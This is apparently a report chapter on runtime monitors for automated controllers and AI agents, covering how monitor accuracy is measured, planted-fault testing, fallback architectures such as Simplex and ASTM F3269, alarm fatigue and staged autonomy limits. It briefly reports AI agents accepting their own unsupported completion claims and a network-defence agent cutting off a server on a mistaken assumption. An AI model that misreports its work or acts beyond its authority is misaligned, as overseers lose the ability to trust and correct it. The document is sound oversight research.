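A test that scored only actions would have rated the three versions equal. All six errors in direct citation came from the two scenarios where no record governed the decision: a harmless change of visual theme and an unresolved proposal about biometrics. The model cited something in every run of both scenarios. An agent that must always give a reason may give an irrelevant one, so the log format should allow "no governing rule found".

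The separate judgement required 20% to 37% more model calls. Salas acknowledges that this extra step may explain the improvement just as well as the stored links do. The test used only five scenarios, all of which Salas wrote, so it shows that right actions and wrong citations can occur together, but not how often.

Further tests covered other parts of the record:

- Evidence of completion. An agent claimed to have finished six tasks, but one lacked the required evidence. Without MATRIX, the agent accepted its own claim in all three runs. MATRIX kept the task open each time, and in a second test it closed the task only after valid evidence arrived.
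- Changes in policy. After an amendment that affected one task out of six, MATRIX repeated only that task. An agent without the links safely repeated all six.
- Missing authority. In 12 runs, a type of policy that the decision required was absent. Phi-4 never proposed referring the case to someone else, but MATRIX forced it to do so every time. MATRIX raised no false alarms in 120 runs where the required types were present.

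If a model still makes a ruling in the missing-authority test, where the required policy is absent, then its citation of that policy in other runs is weak evidence that it decided because of the policy. Good provenance can show that a valid rule covered a decision, but only a test that changes or removes the rule can show whether the decision depended on it.

MATRIX then failed on case files from outside its original scenarios. Separate AI agents prepared 30 files, and reviewers who couldn't see MATRIX's rules judged which were complete. MATRIX blocked all 30, including the seven judged complete. After Salas adjusted how the system interpreted files, it still accepted only three of the 20 complete files in a larger set. A server monitor could fail in the same way if it required an approval number in a field called "approval" but engineers recorded the number under "ticket".

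## How accurate are these monitors?

MATRIX caught every incomplete case file in its first outside test, but only because it blocked all 30 files. Judging a monitor takes several numbers:

- The detection rate is the share of bad decisions that the monitor flags. Some researchers call it recall or coverage.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable decisions that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are right.
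- Detection delay is the time between a bad decision and the alarm.

MATRIX's detection rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, meaning it flagged every file. Its precision was 77% (23 out of 30) because that share of the files was incomplete. A monitor that flagged files at random would have had about the same precision.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a controller makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor detects 90% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones.

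| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable decisions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms are right, a precision of about 8%. With 11 false alarms for every real one, people may well start ignoring the alarms. Catching the tenth bad decision would raise precision only to about 9% (10 of 110 alarms). Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47% (about 9 of 19).

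On a benchmark in which half of the decisions are bad, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be right, and its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, would be 0.94. On the controller's ordinary day, the monitor's F1 score is 0.15. Precision and F1 therefore don't carry over from a benchmark to a deployment unless bad decisions are equally common in both.

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an agent's calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless 30-call runs. Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% was per call, so it isn't comparable with the 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues' rules flagged.

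Very low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to confirm. A team that sees no false alarms in 3,000 harmless decisions can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

The detection rate is harder still to measure in operation. The team can find the monitor's precision by reviewing the day's 109 alarms, but the missed decision is somewhere among the 9,891 that the monitor didn't flag. A random sample of 100 of those would have about a 1% chance of including it.

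### Measuring the effect on the whole system

A detection rate gives every bad decision equal weight and doesn't measure whether the alarm came in time to prevent harm. Suppose a controller that manages a website's servers makes ten bad decisions in a day. Nine remove a server while there is plenty of spare capacity, and the tenth takes the website down. A monitor that catches only the first nine has a detection rate of 90% but doesn't prevent the outage. Another monitor could catch all ten and still not prevent it, if its alarm came a minute after the website failed.

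Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the system around it:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose software never made mistakes.
- Availability cost is how much less of its task the system completes because of the monitor.

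Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. These measures were designed for perception software, such as pedestrian detectors, but they work equally well for decisions. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to estimate the measures by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

In one experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a simulated car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran this scenario 53 times and disturbed the camera images in 12 ways, such as with smoke and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if an image had too little contrast or an object appeared more suddenly than was plausible.

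The monitor did well on individual images, catching about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors and raising false alarms on only 6.5% of images. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In another experiment, a monitor checked possible emergency landing zones for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was assessed separately, but only about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone finally landed. If the monitor rejects a safe zone and there is no other, the drone has to stop its motors and parachute down wherever it is. Similarly, a monitor that blocks the removal of a broken server leaves that server in service.

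Adding monitors tends to catch more errors but also to reject more correct results. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft was in a position the software was designed for, another whether the image looked unusual, and the third whether the software's internal signals looked unusual. The software made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, so only about one rejection in four was right.

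These calculations treat each image separately, so they can't show whether an alarm came in time for the pilot or autopilot to respond. The time left after a fault begins also affects whether a monitor detects it at all. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports detection rates of 38% and 57% for two groups of AI agent runs at the same false-alarm budget. The first group had a median of four steps left after the fault began, and the second had eight. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 53% and 56%. A detection rate measured on long runs may therefore overstate how well a monitor would work on a controller whose mistakes take effect within a few steps.

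### Does accuracy survive retraining?

A tempting way to estimate a system's accident rate is to measure the controller and the monitor separately and multiply:

accidents with the monitor = accidents without it × (1 − coverage)

Coverage here means the share of accidents that the monitor prevents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage stays the same when developers retrain the controller. If it did, developers could measure coverage once and then retest only the controller.

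The researchers used a simulated car controlled by a neural network. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. They recorded each run without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

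| Traffic | Version of the controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove much more safely than version 2 without the monitor, but when the monitor was active, the car crashed more often with version 5 than with version 2. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so the monitor could not prevent a larger share of the remaining crashes. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car crashed 0.174 times per km with version 5. A team that assumed the monitor's coverage was the same as with version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

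This doesn't happen every time a controller improves. Between versions 1 and 2, crashes without the monitor fell by almost half in normal traffic, while the monitor's coverage stayed at 76%. Every version of the car was also extremely unsafe, with even the best crashing about once every 3.4 km. The monitor could brake only just before a recorded crash, so the experiment leaves out accidents caused by needless braking. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

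In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found a similar fall in detection but a better overall outcome. They trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a camera picture whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers selected training examples using the simulator's record, so the robot had no chance to learn to fool the judge.

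| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts in which the arm kept holding the cube above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Undetected failures of this kind, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge missed a larger share of the trained robot's failures because more of them occurred below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures below the rim and none of 160 above it. Still, the trained robot failed so much less often that undetected failures fell by more than 80%. Judged by the miss rate alone, the system would have seemed to get worse.

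The comparison covers one judge, one task and one camera position, and includes only 175 of these failures from the trained robot. Refitting the controller on all attempts, good and bad, raised the miss rate by about ten percentage points, so part of the change came from the refitting method. A different kind of controller might not show the same effect.

A monitor can also become less accurate when the equipment changes, even if the controller stays the same. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. This shield calculates a vehicle's braking distance from its mass and braking force. When those values were out of date, the shield failed to prevent some collisions. Updating the shield prevented them but could make it intervene more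 often.

One response is to retrain the monitor along with the controller. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this with a monitor that checks a learned safety condition, and afterwards no run on its test systems raised an alarm. The lack of alarms could mean that the runs were safe or that the monitor no longer detects faults, so a team should test the monitor again on runs with known faults. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. It recommends rechecking detection errors, delays and the ability to recover together whenever the controller, the monitor or the fallback changes.

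### Before, during and after a run

A monitor's accuracy also depends on how much of a run it can see. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what can be caught from an AI agent's configuration before it starts, from the steps so far, and from the finished trace. Most of the scores aren't comparable across these stages because the questions differ, except in a test that used the same runs, labels and methods at several stages.

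That test asked whether a run would fail. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the model with the most features, seeing more of the run made little difference:

| Task | After a quarter of the run | After the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (376 runs) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
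| Customer service (660 runs) | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Much of the apparent strength of the early warning in the programming result may come from the length of the runs. Failed runs were generally shorter, and a model that used only size scored 0.79 after a quarter of the run. A quarter of a short run is also short, so the number of steps at that point reveals how long the whole run will be. A live monitor can't use this information, because the quarter mark can be identified only after the run ends.

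Even with the full trace of a finished run, a model often fails to identify the mistake that caused the failure. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45.2% of 126 failed runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. In separate repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

Before a run, the task was to flag permissions that an agent had but didn't need. The data were 1,187 configurations from six sources. A set of five rules had an overall F1 score of 0.65, only slightly better than flagging every permission, which scored 0.60. Zhao, the lead author of both papers, repeats the warning in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this overall score hides large differences:

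| Source | How the researchers labelled unneeded permissions | F1, flag everything | F1, five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Language models judged them | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| crewai | Language models judged them | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| sweagent | Declared but unused in a recorded run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| mcp | Language models judged them | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| synthetic | Researchers added them | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| injecagent | Attackers' tools counted as unneeded | 0.75 | 0.96 |

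The rules seem to do best on injecagent, but the first tool listed there is always the one the user needs. A rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest therefore gets a perfect score without using any names. The improvement on n8n is probably more meaningful, although the labels come from language models that may share the same biases. Also, a permission unused in one run may be necessary in another.

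A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure should ask for the result on each data source, along with the score a monitor would get there by flagging everything. If the monitor barely beats that baseline on the source most like the buyer's own system, a high average is weak evidence that it will work well on that system.

### Testing with planted faults

Planting faults gets round the problem of finding the decisions a monitor missed, because the tester knows where each fault is. A team could take copies of the server controller's real logs and make one change to each, such as:

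- adding a fourth removal while three servers are already out of service
- adding several removals and returns of a healthy server
- deleting a removal from the log but leaving it in the network's record
- deleting the reason for a decision

The monitor's detection rate for the planted faults is the share of altered copies of the logs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate per log is the share of unaltered copies it flags, provided someone has checked that the originals are sound. The detection delay is the time from the planted event to the alarm.

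To measure how much a monitor improves safety, the team has to cause the fault in a running test system, for example by making a health check alternate between passing and failing, and compare the results with and without the monitor. Changing a log isn't enough, because it can't show whether an alarm would have prevented harm.

Planted faults can easily be unrealistic. CatchBench sets five conditions for using them as evidence:

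1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No trivial check can find it from traces left by the planting.
3. Altered and unaltered runs are otherwise similar.
4. The labels don't depend on any of the detectors being tested.
5. People confirm that the result is a real fault.

The researchers' own planted faults didn't meet these conditions. In one set, they changed which earlier step a later step depended on. This broke a pattern that every unaltered run followed, so a simple check for that pattern caught every fault. They then built a second set without this flaw, but it hadn't yet passed human review, and they found only 16 suitable places to plant one of its two types of fault, in six of the 660 runs. They therefore didn't count either set as evidence.

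AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), plants faults in an agent's tools, language model and safety checks, and in the messages between agents. It then removes every label and trace of the planting from the data before testing whether a method can diagnose the fault.

A team should also report detection rates separately for each type of fault, because a combined rate can hide a weakness. Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether logs from the programming agent aider faithfully recorded what had happened. It rejected all 14 logs with an invented sentence, but only seven of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected five of 13 honest logs, so it barely distinguished logs with omissions from honest ones. Its detection rate across both kinds of false log was still 75%.

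If a monitor can answer "undecidable", tests of its accuracy should score that answer too. Zhao proposes planting violations in a complete set of records and then deleting fields, entries or the whole independent record, but nobody has yet run this test. A good monitor should switch from "violated" to "undecidable" once the evidence needed to decide is gone.

### Which signals have published accuracy figures?

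Monitors that detect breaches of granted authority have the most accuracy data. Detection and false-alarm rates are available for several monitors of AI agents, but they come mostly from benchmarks where attacks are far more common than in normal use. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be correct at the rates Kekatos and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. ContrAgent's much lower false-alarm rate would help a great deal if it held up outside the benchmark.

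The best figures for detecting missing or false entries in an audit trail come from Dai and colleagues, who compared the trail with an outside log. But they tested the method on only 84 unaltered logs, too few to establish its precision where false logs are rare. Their results are consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. At that rate, if one log in 1,000 were false, only about 3% of alarms would be correct. Figures for detecting false or irrelevant rationales are sparser and vary widely with the task.

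Most evidence on oscillation concerns how often it occurs. Studies of AI agents report what share of runs contain loops, and studies of internet routes report how many routes a given threshold would suppress. To calculate a detector's accuracy, researchers would also need a set of switches independently labelled as justified or needless. The closest available figure is the 92% precision of Hou and colleagues' tool, but that tool examines source code, not running agents.

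There appear to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for monitoring the decision rate of a real controller. The false-alarm intervals in the server example are only predictions from a Poisson distribution. CatchBench doesn't test for a high decision rate or for oscillation. Its closest equivalent is a simple model based on a run's size and event counts, which scored 0.66 on finished programming runs and 0.62 on customer service. Those scores measure how well the model predicts task failure, and a task can fail without the agent overreacting.

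## What should happen when a monitor fires?

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised 11 false alarms for every real one. That does little harm if each alarm only adds a line to a log, but a monitor that shut down the controller each time would probably do more damage than the bad decisions. At that rate, an automatic response is worthwhile only if responding to a real alarm prevents more than 11 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes.

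### From recording to stopping

These are the main responses, roughly in order of force:

| Response | In the server example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the readings behind each removal | Prevents nothing |
| Warn | Alert the engineer on duty | Prevents nothing unless someone acts in time |
| Slow down | Allow one removal a minute | Delays justified removals too |
| Hold the current state | Stop removing and returning server A | May hold the wrong state |
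| Narrow the permitted actions | Allow returns but no removals | Leaves broken servers in service |
| Switch to a fallback | Spread traffic evenly over every server that responds | Serves customers less well |
| Ask a person | Hold the removal of E until an engineer approves it | The engineer may be slow or approve without reading |
| Stop | Switch the controller off | Leaves nothing to handle the next failure |

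Asking a person can be a milder or harsher response than its place in the table suggests, depending on what the controller does while it waits for an answer. The team has to decide that in advance, along with what happens if nobody answers.

Each of the four signals suits different responses:

| Signal | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| High decision rate | Slow the controller down and limit the size of each decision | Ask a person whether there is a real emergency |
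| Oscillation | Hold the safer state | Switch to a fallback |
| Breach of granted authority | Block the action and ask someone entitled to permit it | Narrow the permitted actions |
| Gap in the audit trail | Save the independent record and warn | Allow only actions that are easy to reverse |

When a controller is making decisions at a high rate, slowing it down is a suitable response because the monitor often can't distinguish overreaction from a busy day, and a slower controller can still deal with a real emergency. When the controller is oscillating, holding it in one state stops the oscillation even if nobody knows the cause. AWS's engineers did this by switching off automatic failover. When the controller attempts a single unauthorized action, blocking it usually does little harm if the rules defining the controller's authority are well written.

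A gap in the audit trail is different because the action has already happened, and the cause may be only a logging fault. But one event can call for two responses. The removal of server F was unlogged and also broke the limit of three, so the monitor should treat it as both an audit gap and a breach of authority.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping a system safely usually takes more than stopping its controller. A drone falls if its motors stop, so it needs to land first. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so it may need to pull over. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new, so it may need to undo the move.

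The right response also depends on where the system is. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes monitoring for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway while taxiing. Its possible fallbacks range from estimating its position without the camera to stopping and contacting a remote operator, which works only on the ground. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes a German project on unmanned cargo aircraft in which the safety system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence. Ending the flight is tolerable because the fence keeps the aircraft away from populated areas.

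### The Simplex architecture

A fallback is most useful if engineers can trust it more than the controller it replaces. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998. In it, a monitor switches between an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, and a simple one that engineers can verify.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 35 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but its state is no longer recoverable because the simple controller can't stop it in time.

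The monitor also needs a margin for delays. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the simple controller may take another 0.1 seconds to start, the car can travel four metres before it begins to brake. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 44 metres from the wall, and earlier if the car might be accelerating.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a general form of this rule. At each check, the monitor calculates whether any possible commands could take the robot out of its safe region within the next two checking intervals. If so, it switches away from the advanced controller. This calculation doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller could be a neural network. The drawback is excess caution, since the monitor must allow for terrible commands that the advanced controller would never give.

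Desai and colleagues proved that this design keeps a robot safe under stated assumptions, including that every program runs on schedule. They then ran a simulated surveillance drone for 104 hours. The advanced controller was in charge more than 96% of the time, and the safe controller took over 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours, because the safe controller ran too late.

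### A delivery robot with two controllers

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that delivers parcels along a sidewalk two metres wide and had to stay within one metre of its planned path. The advanced controller was a neural network, and the researchers also made a deliberately poor version by cutting its training short. The simple controller steered towards a point one metre ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

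To find out when the simple controller could recover, they ran about 1.2 million short simulations. They then ran each arrangement 30 times on a simulated 70-metre track with sharp corners:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Poorly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
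| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simple controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

On this track, Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but the robot was barely faster than with the simple controller alone and strayed further from the path. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network with Simplex was 9% faster than the simple controller. A fallback lets a team use a better controller safely, but the team gains little if the fallback runs most of the time.

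The largest distance with Simplex, 0.936 metres, also exceeded the maximum of 0.681 metres expected from the earlier simulations. The sharp corners created situations those simulations hadn't covered. The distance still stayed within the limit, but by a much smaller margin than expected.

### The aircraft standard ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets requirements for this architecture, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard's term for this approach is run-time assurance. Designers set outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the safety system has failed.

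Suppose a website fails when six of its servers are out of service, and the controller can remove one more server after the monitor fires but before the fallback takes over. The monitor should fire when the fourth server goes out, so that no more than five are ever out.

The standard requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They may use the advanced controller only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can handle it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, the monitor and fallback must also meet the level of assurance that the controller's task demands, so a quick script is not an adequate guard for a safety-critical planner.

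The untrusted controller can be human. One of the standard's examples is a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and hands control back.

The standard is less strict about needless interventions. It recommends keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing frequent switching, but requires neither. The designer chooses the numbers.

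### When to switch back

If the monitor uses the same threshold for switching to the simple controller and for switching back, control can oscillate between the two controllers. For example, the advanced controller flies a drone towards a wall until the monitor switches to the simple controller, which moves the drone back just past the threshold. The monitor then returns control and the advanced controller heads for the wall again, so the drone makes no progress even though every switch follows the rule.

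One way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is hysteresis, which returns control to the autonomous controller only when the system is well inside the safe region. Another is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the simple controller in charge for a set period. Jäger and colleagues used at least 12.45 seconds, the longest the simple controller had needed to settle in their simulations. This prevented rapid switching but also helps explain why their robot was so slow.

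*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses the speed at which the safety margin is changing. Part of its rule for returning control is:

margin ≥ *m* × change in the margin per time step

If *m* is 10 and the margin is changing by 0.2 metres per step, the drone must be at least two metres inside the limit, which would last ten steps at that rate. This is an estimate, because the margin may shrink faster once the advanced controller is back in charge. A rule based on the fastest possible change would guarantee the ten steps, but it might leave the simple controller in charge longer than necessary.

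SOTER returns control to the advanced controller only from states where no command could make the drone unsafe within two checking intervals. This protects the drone and guarantees that the advanced controller keeps control for at least one interval. In one of the paper's examples, however, an interval is probably only 150 milliseconds, so the rule does little to prevent oscillation between controllers.

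None of these rules fixes whatever made the advanced controller misbehave, so a team could also limit how often that controller regains control. For example, after three takeovers in an hour, the fallback could stay in charge until someone has investigated.

Another option is to replace the switch with a gradual transition. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mixed a pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16. The pilot had full control far from a limit, and the backup's share grew as the aircraft approached one. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system passed all 14 tests, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Fourteen passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19%. Mixing also requires commands that can vary by degree, such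 as how much traffic to send a server, so it wouldn't work for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a bank transfer.

### If the monitor itself is unavailable

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly. If the monitor crashes, the system can block every action that needs the monitor's approval or allow the controller to continue unchecked. ASTM F3269 requires designers to detect and handle such failures but doesn't specify which response to use.

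When the monitor is down, the case for blocking an action is strongest if the action is harmful and hard to undo. Allowing actions during an outage also gives an attacker a reason to crash the monitor. And the fault that disabled the monitor may have affected the controller too, so bad decisions may be unusually common at that time.

The case for allowing a decision to proceed is that blocking turns every fault in the monitor into a fault in the whole system. If the controller makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten are bad, blocking all 10,000 stops 999 acceptable decisions for every bad one. On average, blocking is worthwhile only if a bad decision does more than 999 times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one. A bad transfer of a company's savings could easily do that much harm, but a bad routine server removal probably wouldn't. Frequent needless blocking may also lead staff to bypass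 the monitor permanently.

When a monitor is down, it usually makes sense to decide separately for each type of action whether the controller may still take it. The server controller could still return servers to service and keep one out, but would need an engineer's approval to remove more. An AI agent could continue to read files but not send money. Whatever the team chooses, the outage should raise its own alarm, because a system that silently allows everything looks the same as one whose monitor has found no problems.

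### Alarms that people ignore

Many responses depend on someone noticing an alarm and believing it. The main standards on this, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the related international standard IEC 62682, come from industrial plants such as refineries. Under both, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, about two is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten is an alarm flood. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms.

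Decision monitors could also cause alarm floods, because one fault can trigger several of them. The events in the ten-minute server log would set off at least five alarms: one each for A's switching, the decision rate, the missing reason for D, the breach of the limit, and the unlogged removal of F. Three controllers with the same trouble would set off at least 15. Combining related alarms into one message would help.

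People can miss real problems when most alarms are false, even if alarms are rare. The monitor in the base-rate example raises 109 alarms a day, fewer than one every ten minutes, but only about 8% are true. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were true. Engineers who responded to 8% of the 109 alarms would, on average, respond to fewer than one of the nine true ones. They would probably do better if they could check each alarm quickly.

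An accurate monitor creates automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 simulated flight task run by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, when a usually reliable aid failed to point out an event, participants who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. A good monitor may therefore make people less likely to notice the bad decisions it misses. A team could measure this by occasionally planting a harmless fault that the monitor won't flag and recording whether anyone notices.

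### Reviewers who can't intervene

Even an attentive reviewer can't control a decision if the alarm comes too late. In the server example, the controller has no margin left at 5:20. If a warning goes out then and an engineer takes two minutes to respond, the controller will already have removed E and F. If the controller instead held the removal of E until the engineer answered, the engineer could decide whether it went ahead.

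The reviewer also needs an alarm that explains the problem, the power to stop the action, and instructions on when to do so. Knight Capital's staff had no such instructions for shutting down their router.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents that defend computer networks, suggests measuring oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. A company would estimate this from records of how quickly staff respond and whether the override works. If staff successfully overrode the agent in time in 12 of 20 drills, the estimate would be 60%, regardless of how many people were watching the screen. The estimate would probably be too high if staff expected the drills.

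### Reducing autonomy in steps

Several recent proposals would gradually take away an AI agent's autonomy. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should gain autonomy only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance, and a named person to handle problems. The paper is conceptual and reports no test of this rule.

Kang and colleagues define four levels for a network-defence agent:

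- Advisory: the agent proposes actions and a person approves them.
- Reversible: the agent acts alone if the action can be undone within a set time.
- High-impact: the agent may take serious actions that people have authorized in advance, and people must review them afterwards.
- Halt: the agent is suspended, with its authority cut to a minimum.

The agent drops to the advisory level when it lacks current information about planned changes to the network. In one scenario, an agent sees files being renamed in bulk, assumes an attack, and cuts off a server that is only undergoing an approved migration. Either knowing about the migration or waiting for approval would have prevented this. If staff rehearse undoing an action and fail, the agent loses the authority to take that action alone until staff pass a new test. Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two written scenarios but didn't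 measure how it works in practice.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, for example by arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. The monitor approves each proposed action, sends it back for revision, vetoes it, or refers it to a person. It never approves an action while uncertainty is unresolved. It can also reduce an agent's autonomy for one type of task without affecting others.

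ClinGuard would track how often staff override its verdicts as a sign of alarm fatigue. If overrides became too frequent, the hospital would test a new threshold in the background and adopt it only after clinicians had reviewed the results. The review matters because a high override rate could mean that the alarms are wrong or that tired staff are dismissing correct ones. Wu and colleagues demonstrated parts of the system on past hospital records but haven't tested it in live care.

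Of these recent designs, only the F-16 system has published results from live use, and in those tests it supervised a human pilot. Its limits were set on physical quantities that sensors measure many times a second. An AI agent's authority is harder to reduce smoothly, because the monitor must first identify which of the agent's actions are risky.

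## What goes wrong when a controller monitors itself?

A fallback helps only if the monitor still works when the controller has gone wrong. That is least likely when the two depend on the same things. The clearest case is one program that both makes decisions and checks them. A separate monitor can have nearly the same problem if it reads the same sensors, reuses the same code, relies on the controller's log or runs on the same language model.

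In the AWS outage, for example, a monitor that used the same health checks as the controller would have classified every needless removal as justified. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault misleads or disables both the controller and the component meant to catch its mistakes.

### Ariane 5's identical backup

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer was supposed to switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

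Both units had the same hardware and software. During the flight, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, and the backup shut down. One cycle (72 milliseconds) later, the active unit shut down for the same reason, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The main computer processed the active unit's error report as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

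The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.

Each unit's check on itself detected the error at once, but the specified response, stopping the processor, caused the damage. Stopping makes sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit probably doesn't have the same one, but this error was in the design, so the response switched off two healthy units.

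The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that testing a unit with simulated signals from Ariane 5's expected flight path would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also calls for sensors to keep sending their best available data instead of stopping. A decision monitor that duplicates the controller's own checks protects against hardware failure but not against a mistake in the checks, so the monitor needs a different design from the controller's.

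### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

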